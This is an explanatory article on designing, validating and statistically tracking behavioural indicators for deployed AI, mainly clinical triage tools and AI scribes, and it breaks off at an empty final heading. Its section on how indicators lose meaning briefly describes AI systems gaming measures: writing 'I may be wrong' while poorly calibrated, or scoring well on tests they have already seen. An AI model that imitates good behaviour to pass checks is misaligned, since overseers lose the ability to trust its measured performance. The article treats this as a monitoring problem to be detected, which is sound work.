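# Behavioural indicators for monitoring deployed AI systems, with clinical AI as the leading case

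## What a behavioural indicator is, and what average accuracy hides

In artificial intelligence (AI) monitoring, a behavioural indicator is a measurable pattern in a system's behaviour, or in how people handle its output, that points to a named hazard in a given use. A hazard is a way the system's behaviour could lead to harm. For a tool that sorts patients by urgency, one hazard is that someone having a heart attack stays at home on the tool's advice. The matching indicator is the share of emergencies that the tool rates as less urgent than they are. This supplements aggregate accuracy, which measures the share of all cases a system gets right and counts every error equally.

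Behavioural indicators are part of post-deployment monitoring, which is any measurement of a system once it is at least partly in working use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains why tests before release are not enough. Developers mostly run those tests in controlled settings, which leave out much of what happens in real use, and an AI system may respond differently to the same input at different times.

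*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) borrows from safety engineering a chain that connects a measurement to a harm. An attribute is an observable property of the system, and a measure puts a figure on it. A criterion is the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable values. When the attribute leaves its safe range, the system may be in a hazardous state, and harm can follow. In the triage tool, the attribute is how it rates emergencies, the measure is the share it rates too low, the criterion might be 2%, and the harm is a death that earlier treatment would have prevented. Without a hazard and a criterion, nobody can say how to respond to a rise from 2% to 4%. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 papers on AI ethics and found that many lacked guidance on thresholds. A full specification also sets out when staff review each metric, who must act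 on a change and what they should do, as in the framework used at Stanford Health Care and described in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025).

### Where indicators come from

An indicator can draw on the system's outputs and actions, its input data, or its users' responses.

Outputs and actions are the most direct evidence, such as how often a system raises an alert, which emergencies it misses, and which instructions it drops from a discharge note. Staff can count alerts immediately. To count missed emergencies, they need to check each output against an outcome label, which is a later record of what was true of the case.

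Data problems can show up much sooner. Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian Directorate of Health, advises health services to check that incoming data are complete and of the expected quality and format. If a laboratory changes the unit in which it reports a blood test, for example, the model keeps producing risk scores, but some are badly wrong. A simple check on the range of incoming values would reveal the fault the same day. Such a check is an operational signal, a measurement that is available while the system runs and needs no outcome label.

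Indicators can also come from the behaviour of the people who use a system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists clusters of clinician overrides (decisions to reject the system's output), the time staff take to process an output, and reports of incidents and near misses. Penda Health, a primary care provider in Kenya, based its main indicator on how clinicians responded to its AI Consult tool. The tool reviews a clinician's decisions and returns green, yellow or red, and it runs again if the clinician changes the decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda's clinical leaders tracked the "left in red" rate, or how often a red warning remained at the end.

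Researchers have given these sources unequal attention. Of the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected, 57.3% assess the model itself, 42.6% its output, 25.4% the interaction between user and output, and 16.2% the input data (some measures count under more than one heading). The collection covers computing papers up to 2023, so it reflects research habits more than hospital practice.

### The basic measures

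Most standard measures come from a single table comparing what the system predicted with what turned out to be true. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The paper uses data on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, and treats any estimate of 10% or more as high risk.

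| Measure | Meaning | ADNEX at the 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all tumours classified correctly | 710 of 894 (79%) |
| Sensitivity | Share of malignant tumours flagged as high risk | 414 of 434 (95%) |
| Specificity | Share of benign tumours left unflagged | 296 of 460 (64%) |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged tumours that were malignant | 414 of 578 (72%) |

The low specificity is deliberate. A 10% threshold means surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour, because they consider a missed cancer that much worse.

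Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a heart test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 87.5%, used on 1,000 people, 200 of them ill. It produces 160 correct alarms and 100 false ones, a positive predictive value of 61.5%. If the same test is used on 10,000 people, 200 of them ill, it produces 160 correct alarms and 1,225 false ones, and the positive predictive value drops to about 12%.

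AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX scored 0.91. AUROC requires no threshold, but it measures only ranking. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would not change the AUROC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. They conclude that no AUROC value is enough to label a model useful.

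Calibration covers what AUROC leaves out, namely how well predicted risks match observed frequencies. Statisticians check it by fitting a simple model to the predictions:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × (log-odds of the predicted risk)

The calibration intercept is a when b is fixed at 1. It should be 0, and a positive value means the predictions are too low on average. The calibration slope is b when it is estimated from the data. It should be 1, and a smaller value means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks set too high and low risks too low. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, close to ideal, but an intercept of 0.81, and 23% more women had cancer than the model predicted. A model can rank patients well and still underestimate their risk. Models in use can also lose calibration while still ranking patients as well as before.

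Drift is a change in inputs, in outcomes or in the relation between them that can alter how a system performs. Label lag is the time between an output and when its outcome label arrives. A model that predicts death within a year has a label lag of up to a year, and during that year nobody can compute its current sensitivity. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviews 39 sources on monitoring methods. Some methods avoid the lag by using the distribution of inputs or outputs, but a shift there is a poor guide to whether performance has changed. Labels can also mislead. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient early and the predicted event never happens, the record shows a false alarm.

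### Two triage systems with the same accuracy

Suppose two triage systems each handle 10,000 patients, 100 of whom are emergencies, and each makes 500 errors. System A's errors are all over-triage, meaning it classifies 500 ordinary cases as emergencies. System B over-triages 440 ordinary cases and under-triages 60 emergencies by classifying them as ordinary.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
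| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Sensitivity (emergencies caught) | 100 of 100 (100%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Specificity | 9,400 of 9,900 (94.9%) | 9,460 of 9,900 (95.6%) |
| Positive predictive value | 100 of 600 (16.7%) | 40 of 480 (8.3%) |

Accuracy does not distinguish the two systems, and the dangerous one has slightly higher specificity. A third system that called nobody an emergency would be more accurate than either, at 99%. Van Calster and colleagues describe this as a general problem, because the rarer the outcome, the easier it is to score well by labelling everyone low risk.

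Average accuracy treats a missed emergency as no worse than a false alarm. Suppose instead that a missed emergency counts w times as much. System A's errors then total 500 and System B's total 440 + 60w, so the two are equal only if w is 1. With the nine-to-one ratio from the ovarian example, System B's total is 980, almost twice System A's.

Real systems can diverge in much the same way. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave each chatbot 112 written psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency. Accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 71.8%, but the chatbots under-triaged only 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), and 97.1% of all their errors were over-triage. Accuracy and emergency sensitivity moved in opposite directions between some model versions. The newer Gemini Pro gained 25.0 points in accuracy but lost 3.6 in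 emergency sensitivity, while the newer Claude Sonnet lost 5.4 points in accuracy and gained 7.1 in emergency sensitivity. Each chatbot saw only 28 emergency cases, so those changes in sensitivity amount to one case and two cases, a weak basis for ranking the versions.

Studies with real patients show a similar pattern for older, rule-based tools. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a Finnish symptom checker that matched the nurse's triage level exactly in 53.7% of 877 patients. 97.6% of its advice met the study's definition of safe, which included over-cautious advice and some advice that was less cautious than the nurse's. A Canadian prototype was 73% accurate and identified all ten emergencies, but ten cases are too few to rule out a true sensitivity of around 70%.

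### Severity, direction, concentration and change

Average accuracy hides how severe the errors are, because a harmless error and a life-threatening one each count once. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist marked which wrong options in a 200-question test would be high-risk errors, meaning that they could plausibly cause meaningful clinical harm if acted on. Without reference material, 34 language models gave wrong answers 26.5% of the time on average. High-risk errors made up 12.0% of all answers, a little under half of the wrong ones.

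Average accuracy also hides the direction of errors, since over-triage and under-triage lower it by the same amount. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's consumer health tool was right in 93.0% of responses to semi-urgent cases, but rated urgency too high in 64.8% of responses to non-urgent cases and too low in 51.6% of responses to emergencies. The emergency figure rests on four written cases in 16 variants each, and such rates also depend on the form of the answer. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that six other models under-triaged the same four cases 17% of the time with the original prompt, which demands a single letter, and 50% of the time when they answered patient-style messages in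 free text. The 51.6% is therefore evidence that the tool can miss emergencies, but a poor estimate of how often it does.

Errors may also cluster in a subgroup of patients or a handful of cases, and an average over everyone dilutes them. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test. In Wind and colleagues' test, between 52.9% and 97.1% of the models made high-risk errors on each of the 15 most dangerous questions. Clustering by patient group is harder to see because few people check for it. None of the four studies in Alamoudi and colleagues' review compared triage accuracy across sociodemographic groups, yet *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that a system's overall accuracy can stay stable while it underperforms for certain ethnic groups.

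Finally, a figure pooled over a long period averages good weeks with bad ones and hides change over time. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a deployment in New York where continuous monitoring of 2,914,264 records showed a drop in performance during severe weather that evaluation before deployment had not shown.

### Why indicators depend on the domain, and what accuracy is still for

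The same behaviour can be safe in one use and harmful in another. If a hospital assistant declines to suggest a drug dose because the patient's weight is missing, a pharmacist looks up the weight and little harm is done. If a public chatbot declines to respond to someone who describes an overdose, that person may get no help. A refusal rate that is reassuring in the hospital assistant would therefore be alarming in the chatbot. Requests for more information are also ambiguous. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of free-text answers to the four emergency cases made the advice to seek urgent care conditional on something the patient should check or report. This is sensible in a conversation but counts as a miss in a test that allows only one reply.

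The right balance of errors varies even for one model and one decision. Clinicians from different countries put the threshold for advanced surgery with ADNEX between 5% and 40%. The Royal College of Radiologists, in its guidance *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging*, therefore asks hospitals to tailor monitoring to each device. But tailored indicators transfer badly between uses. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report complained that metrics specific to each use prevent them from building shared monitoring tools.

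Accuracy is still necessary because a useless system can satisfy a narrow indicator. A triage system that sends everyone to the emergency department misses no emergencies, and its failure shows up only in a measure that also counts false alarms. The psychiatric chatbots tended to rate cases as too urgent, with an accuracy of 19.6% on cases that needed an assessment within a week. An indicator also covers only the hazard it was defined for, so accuracy on a labelled sample is needed to count errors that nobody foresaw.

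Accuracy is a crude measure for fine comparisons, though. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its predicted risks moved closer to the observed frequencies, but its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell. Accuracy is better suited to catching large failures, for instance when a supplier delivers an update. Helsedirektoratet recommends validating each new model version on a fixed test dataset, which can reveal a sharp drop in accuracy before the version is used on any patient.

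## How an indicator is defined and validated

An AI scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the note. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note that leaves out the clinician's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. Everything else in the note can be correct, so the omission would barely lower average accuracy. To monitor such omissions, a hospital needs an indicator defined precisely enough that two people working from the same records get the same number.

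### From hazard to specification

The definition starts from the harm. In this example, a patient's chest pain returns at home, and the patient is having a heart attack but calls for help too late. The next step is to trace how a note that omits the emergency instruction could contribute. The patient heard the instruction but may forget it, and a visit summary generated from the note will not repeat it. A nurse who takes the patient's call two days later may open the note, find no emergency plan and offer a routine appointment. The clinician who signs the draft note can prevent this by catching the omission. Engineers trace failures systematically using failure mode and effects analysis, which lists how each step of a process can fail and what would follow.

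The hospital could then count late heart attacks, which is an outcome measure, or incomplete notes, which is a process measure. *Measuring Quality of Care Under Medicare and Medicaid* (Jencks, 1995) compares the two kinds for the US public insurance programmes. The public finds outcomes persuasive, but they can take months or years to appear, need large samples when they are rare, and depend on how ill the patients already were. Staff can observe a process at once, and a bad result shows what needs fixing, but someone has to show that the process affects the outcome. A process measure suits the chest-pain case because the outcome is rare and comes too late to help the patient.

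The observable sign is a signed note that lacks an instruction the clinician gave aloud. A hospital could check the AI scribe's draft instead, which would isolate the scribe's error rate, but an omission that the clinician corrects before signing does no harm. Checking both the draft and the signed note shows how many omissions clinicians catch.

The last step is to write the definition down. An advisory committee at NICE, England's health guidance body, applies NICE's *Criteria to appraise the validity of indicators* to new indicators. The criteria require a numerator, a denominator, exclusions and an expected population size. The specification below adds an owner and a response.

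| Element | Specification for the chest-pain instruction |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A patient with returning chest pain delays emergency care because the record lacks the instruction |
| Numerator | Signed notes that omit the instruction |
| Denominator | Recorded visits in which the clinician gave the instruction |
| Exclusions | Visits that ended in transfer to an emergency department; unusable recordings, with their number reported separately |
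| Time window | The note as it stands 24 hours after the visit, with weekly totals |
| Data source | The visit recording, compared with the signed note |
| Threshold | Any confirmed omission for the individual patient; 2% for the system |
| Owner | A named clinical safety lead |
| Response | Correct the note and contact the patient the same day; above 2%, find the cause and go back to the previous software version if an update is responsible |

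The 24 hours and the 2% are examples, and each hospital would have to set its own. The denominator needs the most care. Suppose a clinic produces 10,000 notes, clinicians gave the chest-pain instruction in 500 of those visits, and the scribe left it out of 100 notes. The omission rate is 1% if the denominator is all notes, which is below the threshold, but 20% if it is only the visits where the instruction was given, which is ten times the threshold. The rate across all notes would also fall whenever the clinic saw fewer patients with chest pain, even if the scribe was no more reliable.

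The table has two thresholds because an omitted emergency instruction justifies both tracking the proportion of omissions and investigating every single one. *Defining and classifying clinical indicators for quality improvement* (2003) calls the first kind of indicator rate-based and the second kind sentinel. But a cut-off can distract from the problem. Jencks describes how hospitals measured the time from a heart attack patient's arrival to treatment with a clot-dissolving drug. Reporting the share treated within an hour tended to start a debate about whether an hour was the right limit, while a chart of all the waiting times showed that nearly everybody was waiting too long.

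Small differences in how an indicator is specified can greatly change its result. *Estimating the Frequency of Inpatient Adverse Events Using a 2-Step Retrospective Chart Review* (2025) applied two versions of a record-review tool to two similar groups of 100 patients. One version detected one adverse event (an injury caused by medical care), and the other detected 30.

### Tests of validity

A precisely defined indicator can still measure the wrong thing. The sign has to represent the hazard, a property that *What is meant by validity in maternal and newborn health measurement?* (Benova, Moller and colleagues, 2020) calls construct validity. A checklist for notes that has no item on follow-up instructions lacks this property, however consistently reviewers apply it. Reviewers also need a rule for borderline wording, such as "return precautions given", which shows that the clinician said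 something but would not help the nurse on the phone. Expert panels can settle such questions before anyone collects data. In *Framework and indicator testing protocol for developing and piloting quality indicators*, Campbell, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) had ten family doctors rate each proposed indicator for clarity and necessity. An indicator went forward only if its median rating was between 7 and 9 and at least 80% of its ratings fell in that range.

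The next test compares the indicator with expert review of the same cases. Benova and colleagues class this as criterion validity when the review serves as the reference standard. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that several clinicians apply the same criteria independently, without seeing the automated result or each other's ratings, and that the team decide beforehand how to resolve disagreements. Blinding matters because people defer to what they have seen. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

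High agreement with clinicians is not enough for an automated check to pass validation. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example in which the check and the clinicians agree on 90 of 100 notes, and the other 10 are five missed faults and five false alarms. The check's sensitivity is 90% if 50 of the notes are unsafe, because it caught 45 of them, but zero if only five are unsafe, because it missed them all.

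Experts are also an imperfect reference. Researchers usually measure their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. *The incidence, root-causes, and outcomes of adverse events in surgical units* reports that in Dutch hospitals, kappa was only 0.25 for whether an adverse event had occurred and 0.40 for whether it was preventable. This low agreement is a reason to prefer narrow indicators. Reviewers can settle whether a note contains the chest-pain instruction by checking the recording, but good clinicians can reasonably disagree about whether a note is "complete enough", so scores on that indicator would depend on who reviewed the note.

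Showing that an indicator predicts later harm is harder, and few indicators have been tested this way. Benova and colleagues found that studies of maternal and newborn indicators had mostly compared them with a reference taken at the same time. For the chest-pain indicator, a study would follow patients whose notes lacked the instruction and similar patients whose notes kept it, and compare how quickly they sought help. Suppose 4% of the first group and 2% of the second delay emergency care. Researchers would need about 1,140 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 100 omissions per 10,000 notes, that means collecting 114,000 notes. Staff who discover an omission are also ethically obliged to correct it, which may prevent the harm the study is meant to measure. Evidence for such an indicator will therefore usually be indirect. Jencks accepts this for process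 measures, which can rely on earlier research on the treatment for proof.

An indicator must also give warning while someone can still act. Comparing notes with recordings every night may let staff contact a patient before the pain returns. A monthly comparison will often be too late for that patient, but it can still expose a faulty software version before it affects thousands more. Human review adds to the delay, and if a nightly check produces more flags than staff can read in a day, the unread flags pile up and warnings arrive later.

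Finally, repeated measurement has to give similar results. The precision needed depends on how the indicator is used. Jencks argues that an indicator too rough to compare hospitals fairly can still help one hospital follow its own performance, if it rises when care improves and falls when care gets worse. He adds that a manager who waited for statistical significance before investigating a possible outbreak of infection would deserve censure. Publishing a ranking of AI scribes would require far better data than deciding to investigate one.

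Desk-based tests miss some problems that appear when people start using an indicator. In 2004 the UK government introduced a pay-for-performance scheme for family practices with 146 indicators, none of them piloted, and some of the practical problems took up to six months to correct. Campbell and colleagues later piloted 13 new indicators for six months in a sample of practices, using data extraction, workload diaries and staff interviews. Twelve passed, but the other, on palliative care, had problems that no statistical test would have revealed. It was technically feasible and reliable, but practice staff found it unacceptable and the interviews raised concerns that it could harm patients. *Quality of patient safety indicators in intensive care units* (Pimenta, Mata and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals often adopt safety indicators without proper development and validation.

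### How well trigger tools performed

Trigger tools have the longest record of testing signs of harm against a fuller review. A trigger is an item in a patient's record that prompts a closer look. *The Emergence of the Trigger Tool as the Premier Measurement Strategy* (Sharek, 2012) gives the examples of a rising creatinine level, which can indicate kidney damage, and a prescription for naloxone, an opioid antidote. The best-known version is the Global Trigger Tool, which the US Institute for Healthcare Improvement developed in 2003. A reviewer, usually a nurse, spends up to 20 minutes searching a record for any of 53 triggers. When one appears, the reviewer investigates whether harm occurred, and a physician confirms or rejects the finding.

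*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three detection methods on 795 records from three US hospitals. Of the 393 adverse events detected, the Global Trigger Tool found 354, automated screening of discharge codes found 35 and voluntary staff reports found 4. At one hospital, a physician-led team also reviewed the complete records, which made it possible to estimate how many harmed patients each method identified.

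| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 94.9% | 100% |
| Utah/Missouri classification (discharge codes) | 46.6% | 90.1% |
| Patient Safety Indicators (discharge codes) | 5.8% | 98.5% |
| Voluntary reports | 0% | 100% |

These are the best results in the literature, and they probably overstate the tool's accuracy. Several of the researchers had helped to develop it or worked for the institute behind it, and even a complete record contains only what staff wrote down. A later review, *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025), reports lower figures for the Global Trigger Tool, with an average sensitivity of 86.6%, specificity of 68.2% and positive predictive value of 54.5%. These averages are unweighted by study size and come from about ten of the 75 studies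 that used the tool. Of all 100 studies in the review, 66 reported no predictive values, so they don't show how often a trigger is right.

Many validation studies use designs that cannot measure sensitivity. *A scoping review of the methodological approaches used in retrospective chart reviews* (2024) covers 56 studies that checked hospitals' administrative data against patient records. In 24 of them, the researchers reviewed only records that the data had already flagged. They could therefore measure how many flags were false, but not how many harmed patients the flags missed.

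The performance of individual triggers also varies widely between hospitals. Musy, Ausserhofer and colleagues (2018), in *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records*, found that the positive predictive value of naloxone as an automated trigger ranged from 20% to 91% across five studies. The median across all triggers was 40%. Poor descriptions of methods made the spread difficult to interpret. The total number of adverse events detected varies widely too. Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues (2022), in *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, pooled 54 studies and found 30 adverse events per 100 admissions, but estimated that the rate in a further study could be anywhere from 5.4 to 164.7. A hospital that adopts another hospital's indicator to monitor its AI scribe should expect to measure the indicator's predictive value again.

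### The base-rate problem

As with the heart test described earlier, rare faults make even a good check produce mostly false alarms. If prevalence is the share of notes with a true fault, the formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In the clinic with 10,000 notes, 100 omit the chest-pain instruction. An automated check with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would catch 80 of those 100 notes. It would also flag 5% of the 9,900 sound notes, which is 495. Staff would therefore have 575 flagged notes to read, of which only 80 (14%) omit the instruction.

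| Check | Notes flagged | True faults among them | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 notes, specificity 95% | 575 | 80 | 14% |
| All 10,000 notes, specificity 99% | 179 | 80 | 45% |
| Only the 500 visits with the instruction, specificity 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The last row shows the effect of changing the denominator. If the hospital first searches the recordings for the instruction and runs the same check only on the 500 visits that contain it, the false alarms fall from 495 to 20. This assumes that the search finds every such visit and that the check works equally well on them, so the real gain would be smaller.

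The same arithmetic makes trigger tools look better in hospitals, where adverse events are common, than they would in AI monitoring. Classen and colleagues found adverse events in 33.2% of admissions. At that prevalence, a sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 68.2% give a positive predictive value of about 58%, which would drop to less than 3% at a prevalence of 1%.

Missed faults are harder to find than false alarms. In the example, the check failed to flag 20 faulty notes, which remain among 9,425 unflagged ones. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases to estimate how many faults the check misses. A sample of 100 notes would have only a 19% chance of including even one of the 20, and the hospital would have to read about 1,300 for a 95% chance. If it sampled only the unflagged notes from the 500 relevant visits, it would need fewer than 60. When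 faults are rare, finding none in a small random sample is therefore weak evidence that the check catches them.

An indicator with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. If a reviewer can compare a flagged note with the recording in a minute, checking 575 notes takes less than ten hours, which may be worthwhile to correct 80 dangerous omissions. But the low value does rule out acting on a flag automatically or treating the number of flags as the number of faults.

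### General and domain-specific proposals

The chest-pain indicator covers one hazard in one kind of document, so a hospital would need many like it. Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, propose signals for use in any setting. They suggest watching for four patterns across many interactions: sudden changes in output volume, repeated use of similar text or structure, artificial personas that persist over time, and the spread of similar content between platforms. They intend these as early warnings for human analysts to interpret, not as proof of misuse. Their framework is conceptual, and they present no data.

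An organisation can collect such signals cheaply and without access to the model's internals, but their meaning depends on the setting. Hospital notes follow templates, so they often share the same structure. If the same paragraph of examination findings appears in the notes of 40 patients, though, the AI scribe may be inventing the findings. A winter flu outbreak raises the volume of notes even when the system is working correctly.

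It makes sense to judge these signals as triggers. To validate one, researchers would have to name a hazard, set a baseline for the setting, and have blinded reviewers examine periods with and without an alarm. They would then report how many alarms pointed to a real problem, how many problems raised no alarm, and whether the alarm came before users complained. Testing the claim that the signals are domain-neutral would require repeating this in several domains. Skumanich and Kim want to collect signals without storing raw content, which protects privacy but makes validation harder, because reviewers cannot confirm that reused text is harmful without reading some of it.

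*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes the Machine Mindprint, a profile of a system's behavioural traits. It has eight dimensions, including calibration, resistance to suggestion, faithfulness to sources and proper use of tools. Each profile applies to one version of the system in one domain, and the weight given to each trait varies by domain. Testers measure the traits with sets of probes, for instance by having a user confidently assert something false.

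This is closer to a behavioural indicator than a count of outputs is, because a tendency to give way to a mistaken clinician is a recognisable hazard. But a trait score needs more evidence behind it before it can indicate harm. The same system would have to get a similar score when testers repeat or reword the probes, and the eight dimensions would have to be distinct enough to justify eight scores. Most importantly, the scores would have to predict errors in real work, so that scribes with low resistance to suggestion record more false statements from patients and staff. A weighting for healthcare is worth having only if it predicts harmful errors in new clinical data better than both equal weights and plain accuracy do. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin accept reliability and validity as requirements for their programme, and their proposal should be judged by them.

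### How indicators lose their meaning

An indicator that works well for observation can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target that people are held accountable for. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. For example, a supplier could reduce the chest-pain indicator's omission rate to zero by adding the emergency instruction to every note. The notes would then record advice that many patients never received, and clinicians would learn to skip the instruction because it appears everywhere. The same thing can happen unintentionally when a team tunes a scribe on an automated grader's scores.

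A perfect score is therefore a reason to look more closely. Jencks gives the example of breast screening. A clinic that screens 80% of older women almost certainly provides better care than one that screens 40%, but a clinic that reaches 100% is probably also screening women who are dying or who have had both breasts removed. For the scribe, the natural safeguard is a second indicator that counts notes with an emergency instruction the clinician never gave, because a scribe that added the instruction to every note would do better on the first indicator but much worse on the second.

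Staff who have to explain every omission may also begin to classify awkward recordings as unusable, so the specification reports the number of unusable recordings separately. Campbell and colleagues asked practice staff about this kind of gaming during their pilots. They also found that, for patients with serious mental illness, separate targets for blood pressure, cholesterol and other measurements risked drawing attention away from overall physical health. A hospital that monitors only the chest-pain instruction could likewise end up with a scribe that always preserves it but omits the advice about a new blood thinner.

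AI systems pose an added difficulty because they can reproduce the outward form of good behaviour. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin note that a model may write "I may be wrong" and still be poorly calibrated. The phrase would raise the model's score on an indicator that counts expressions of uncertainty. They recommend varying the probes and generating new scenarios, so that a system cannot score well just because it has seen the test before. Similarly, Abou Mrad and colleagues note that hidden test cases stop being independent once their results are used to guide revisions.

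The pressure to game an indicator depends on how managers use it. NICE accepts an indicator only if the result is within the control of the people it measures. Clinicians who cannot change the scribe's software can only correct notes by hand or find ways around the indicator, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible for the scribe's omission rate. Jencks warns that publishing comparisons makes hospitals defensive and honest improvement harder. Supporting improvement and informing the public require different data, and he reports that Medicare did not plan to publish individual providers' results that it had collected mainly to improve care.

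## How a real change is told from chance

Suppose a small clinic has 50 visits a month in which the clinician gives the chest-pain instruction, and its AI scribe normally omits the instruction from 1% of the notes. One omission makes the monthly rate 2%, and two make it 4%. An alarm set to go off above 2% will do so in about 9% of months, or roughly once a year, even if the scribe has not changed.

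When harms are rare, a monthly threshold is more likely to detect a change late. Suppose one output in 1,000 normally leads to harm, and a hospital has 500 outputs a month. An alarm that goes off at three or more harmful events in a month would give a false alarm only about once in six years. But if the rate of harm doubled, the hospital would wait a year on average for the alarm.

### Control charts

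A control chart plots an indicator over time, with limits that separate chance variation from a likely change. The traditional Shewhart chart for a proportion usually puts its upper limit three standard deviations above the normal rate p, where n is the number of cases in the period:

upper limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With a normal omission rate of 1%, the limit is 5.2% in a month with 50 visits and 1.9% in a month with 1,000. A clinic with 50 visits a month would have a false alarm about once in six years. But the chart tests each month separately, so three months in a row at 4% would not trigger an alarm. That is six omissions in 150 visits, and at a rate of 1%, six or more would occur by chance less than 0.5% of the time.

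The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence forward from one case to the next. For a yes-or-no event, the score after case t is:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + W)

A CUSUM chart keeps a running score that starts at zero and cannot fall below it. After each case, a weight W is added to the score. W is ln(p1/p0) if the event occurs and ln((1−p1)/(1−p0)) if it does not, where p0 is the normal rate and p1 is a raised rate worth detecting. The chart triggers an alarm when the score reaches a limit h. Reynolds and Stoumbos showed in 1999 that this chart detects changes substantially faster than grouping cases into samples and plotting each sample's rate.

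To detect a doubling from 1% to 2%, each omission adds 0.693 to the score and each sound note subtracts 0.0102, so about 68 sound notes cancel one omission. At the normal rate, the score falls by 0.00312 per case on average. At the doubled rate, it rises by 0.00391. The standard approximations for the average number of cases are:

from the change to the alarm ≈ (h + e^(−h) − 1) / 0.00391

between false alarms ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / 0.00312

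| Alarm limit h | Cases from the change to the alarm | Cases between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 520 | 5,200 |
| 4 | 770 | 15,900 |
| 5 | 1,020 | 45,700 |

A hospital with 100 relevant visits a week and a limit of 4 would detect the doubling after about eight weeks and have a false alarm about every three years. By the time it detected the doubling, the scribe would have omitted the instruction about 15 times, compared with the eight expected at the normal rate.

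These figures assume that the cases are independent, that each gets a correct label immediately, and that the rate jumps to 2% while the score is at zero. They also leave out overshoot, the amount by which an omission usually carries the score past 4. Correcting for it raises the two averages to about 830 and 20,000 cases.

The calculation also assumes that the hospital knows its normal rate. If the true rate were 1.2% instead of 1%, the chart would give a false alarm about every 5,500 cases, nearly three times as often as at 1%. Estimating a 1% rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 baseline cases. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) presents a CUSUM that adjusts its limits for this uncertainty, but this chart still produced too many false alarms when the baseline sample was small.

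The assumption that cases are independent is often wrong too, because a faulty template or a poor microphone can spoil several notes in a row. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, calculated how this affects false alarms when the normal rate is 1%. Their standard CUSUM gave a false alarm about every 29,000 cases when cases were independent, but about every 12,700 when neighbouring cases had a correlation of only 0.10.

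A change in the mix of patients can also look like a change in the system. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* describes a CUSUM chart for surgical deaths that adjusts for each patient's predicted risk. When the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds of death, the score W is ln 2 − ln(1 + risk) for a death and −ln(1 + risk) for a survivor. A death adds 0.67 if the patient's predicted risk was 2%, but only 0.29 if it was 50%.

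*KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing the fairness of clinical risk models, shows the trade-off in choosing an alarm limit. Its developers inserted a shift into 48 monitoring runs covering 16 diseases. Doubling the limit cut false alarms from 59 to 11. The number of shifts detected fell only from 41 to 38, but the average delay in detecting them rose from 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring windows.

### When reviewers find nothing

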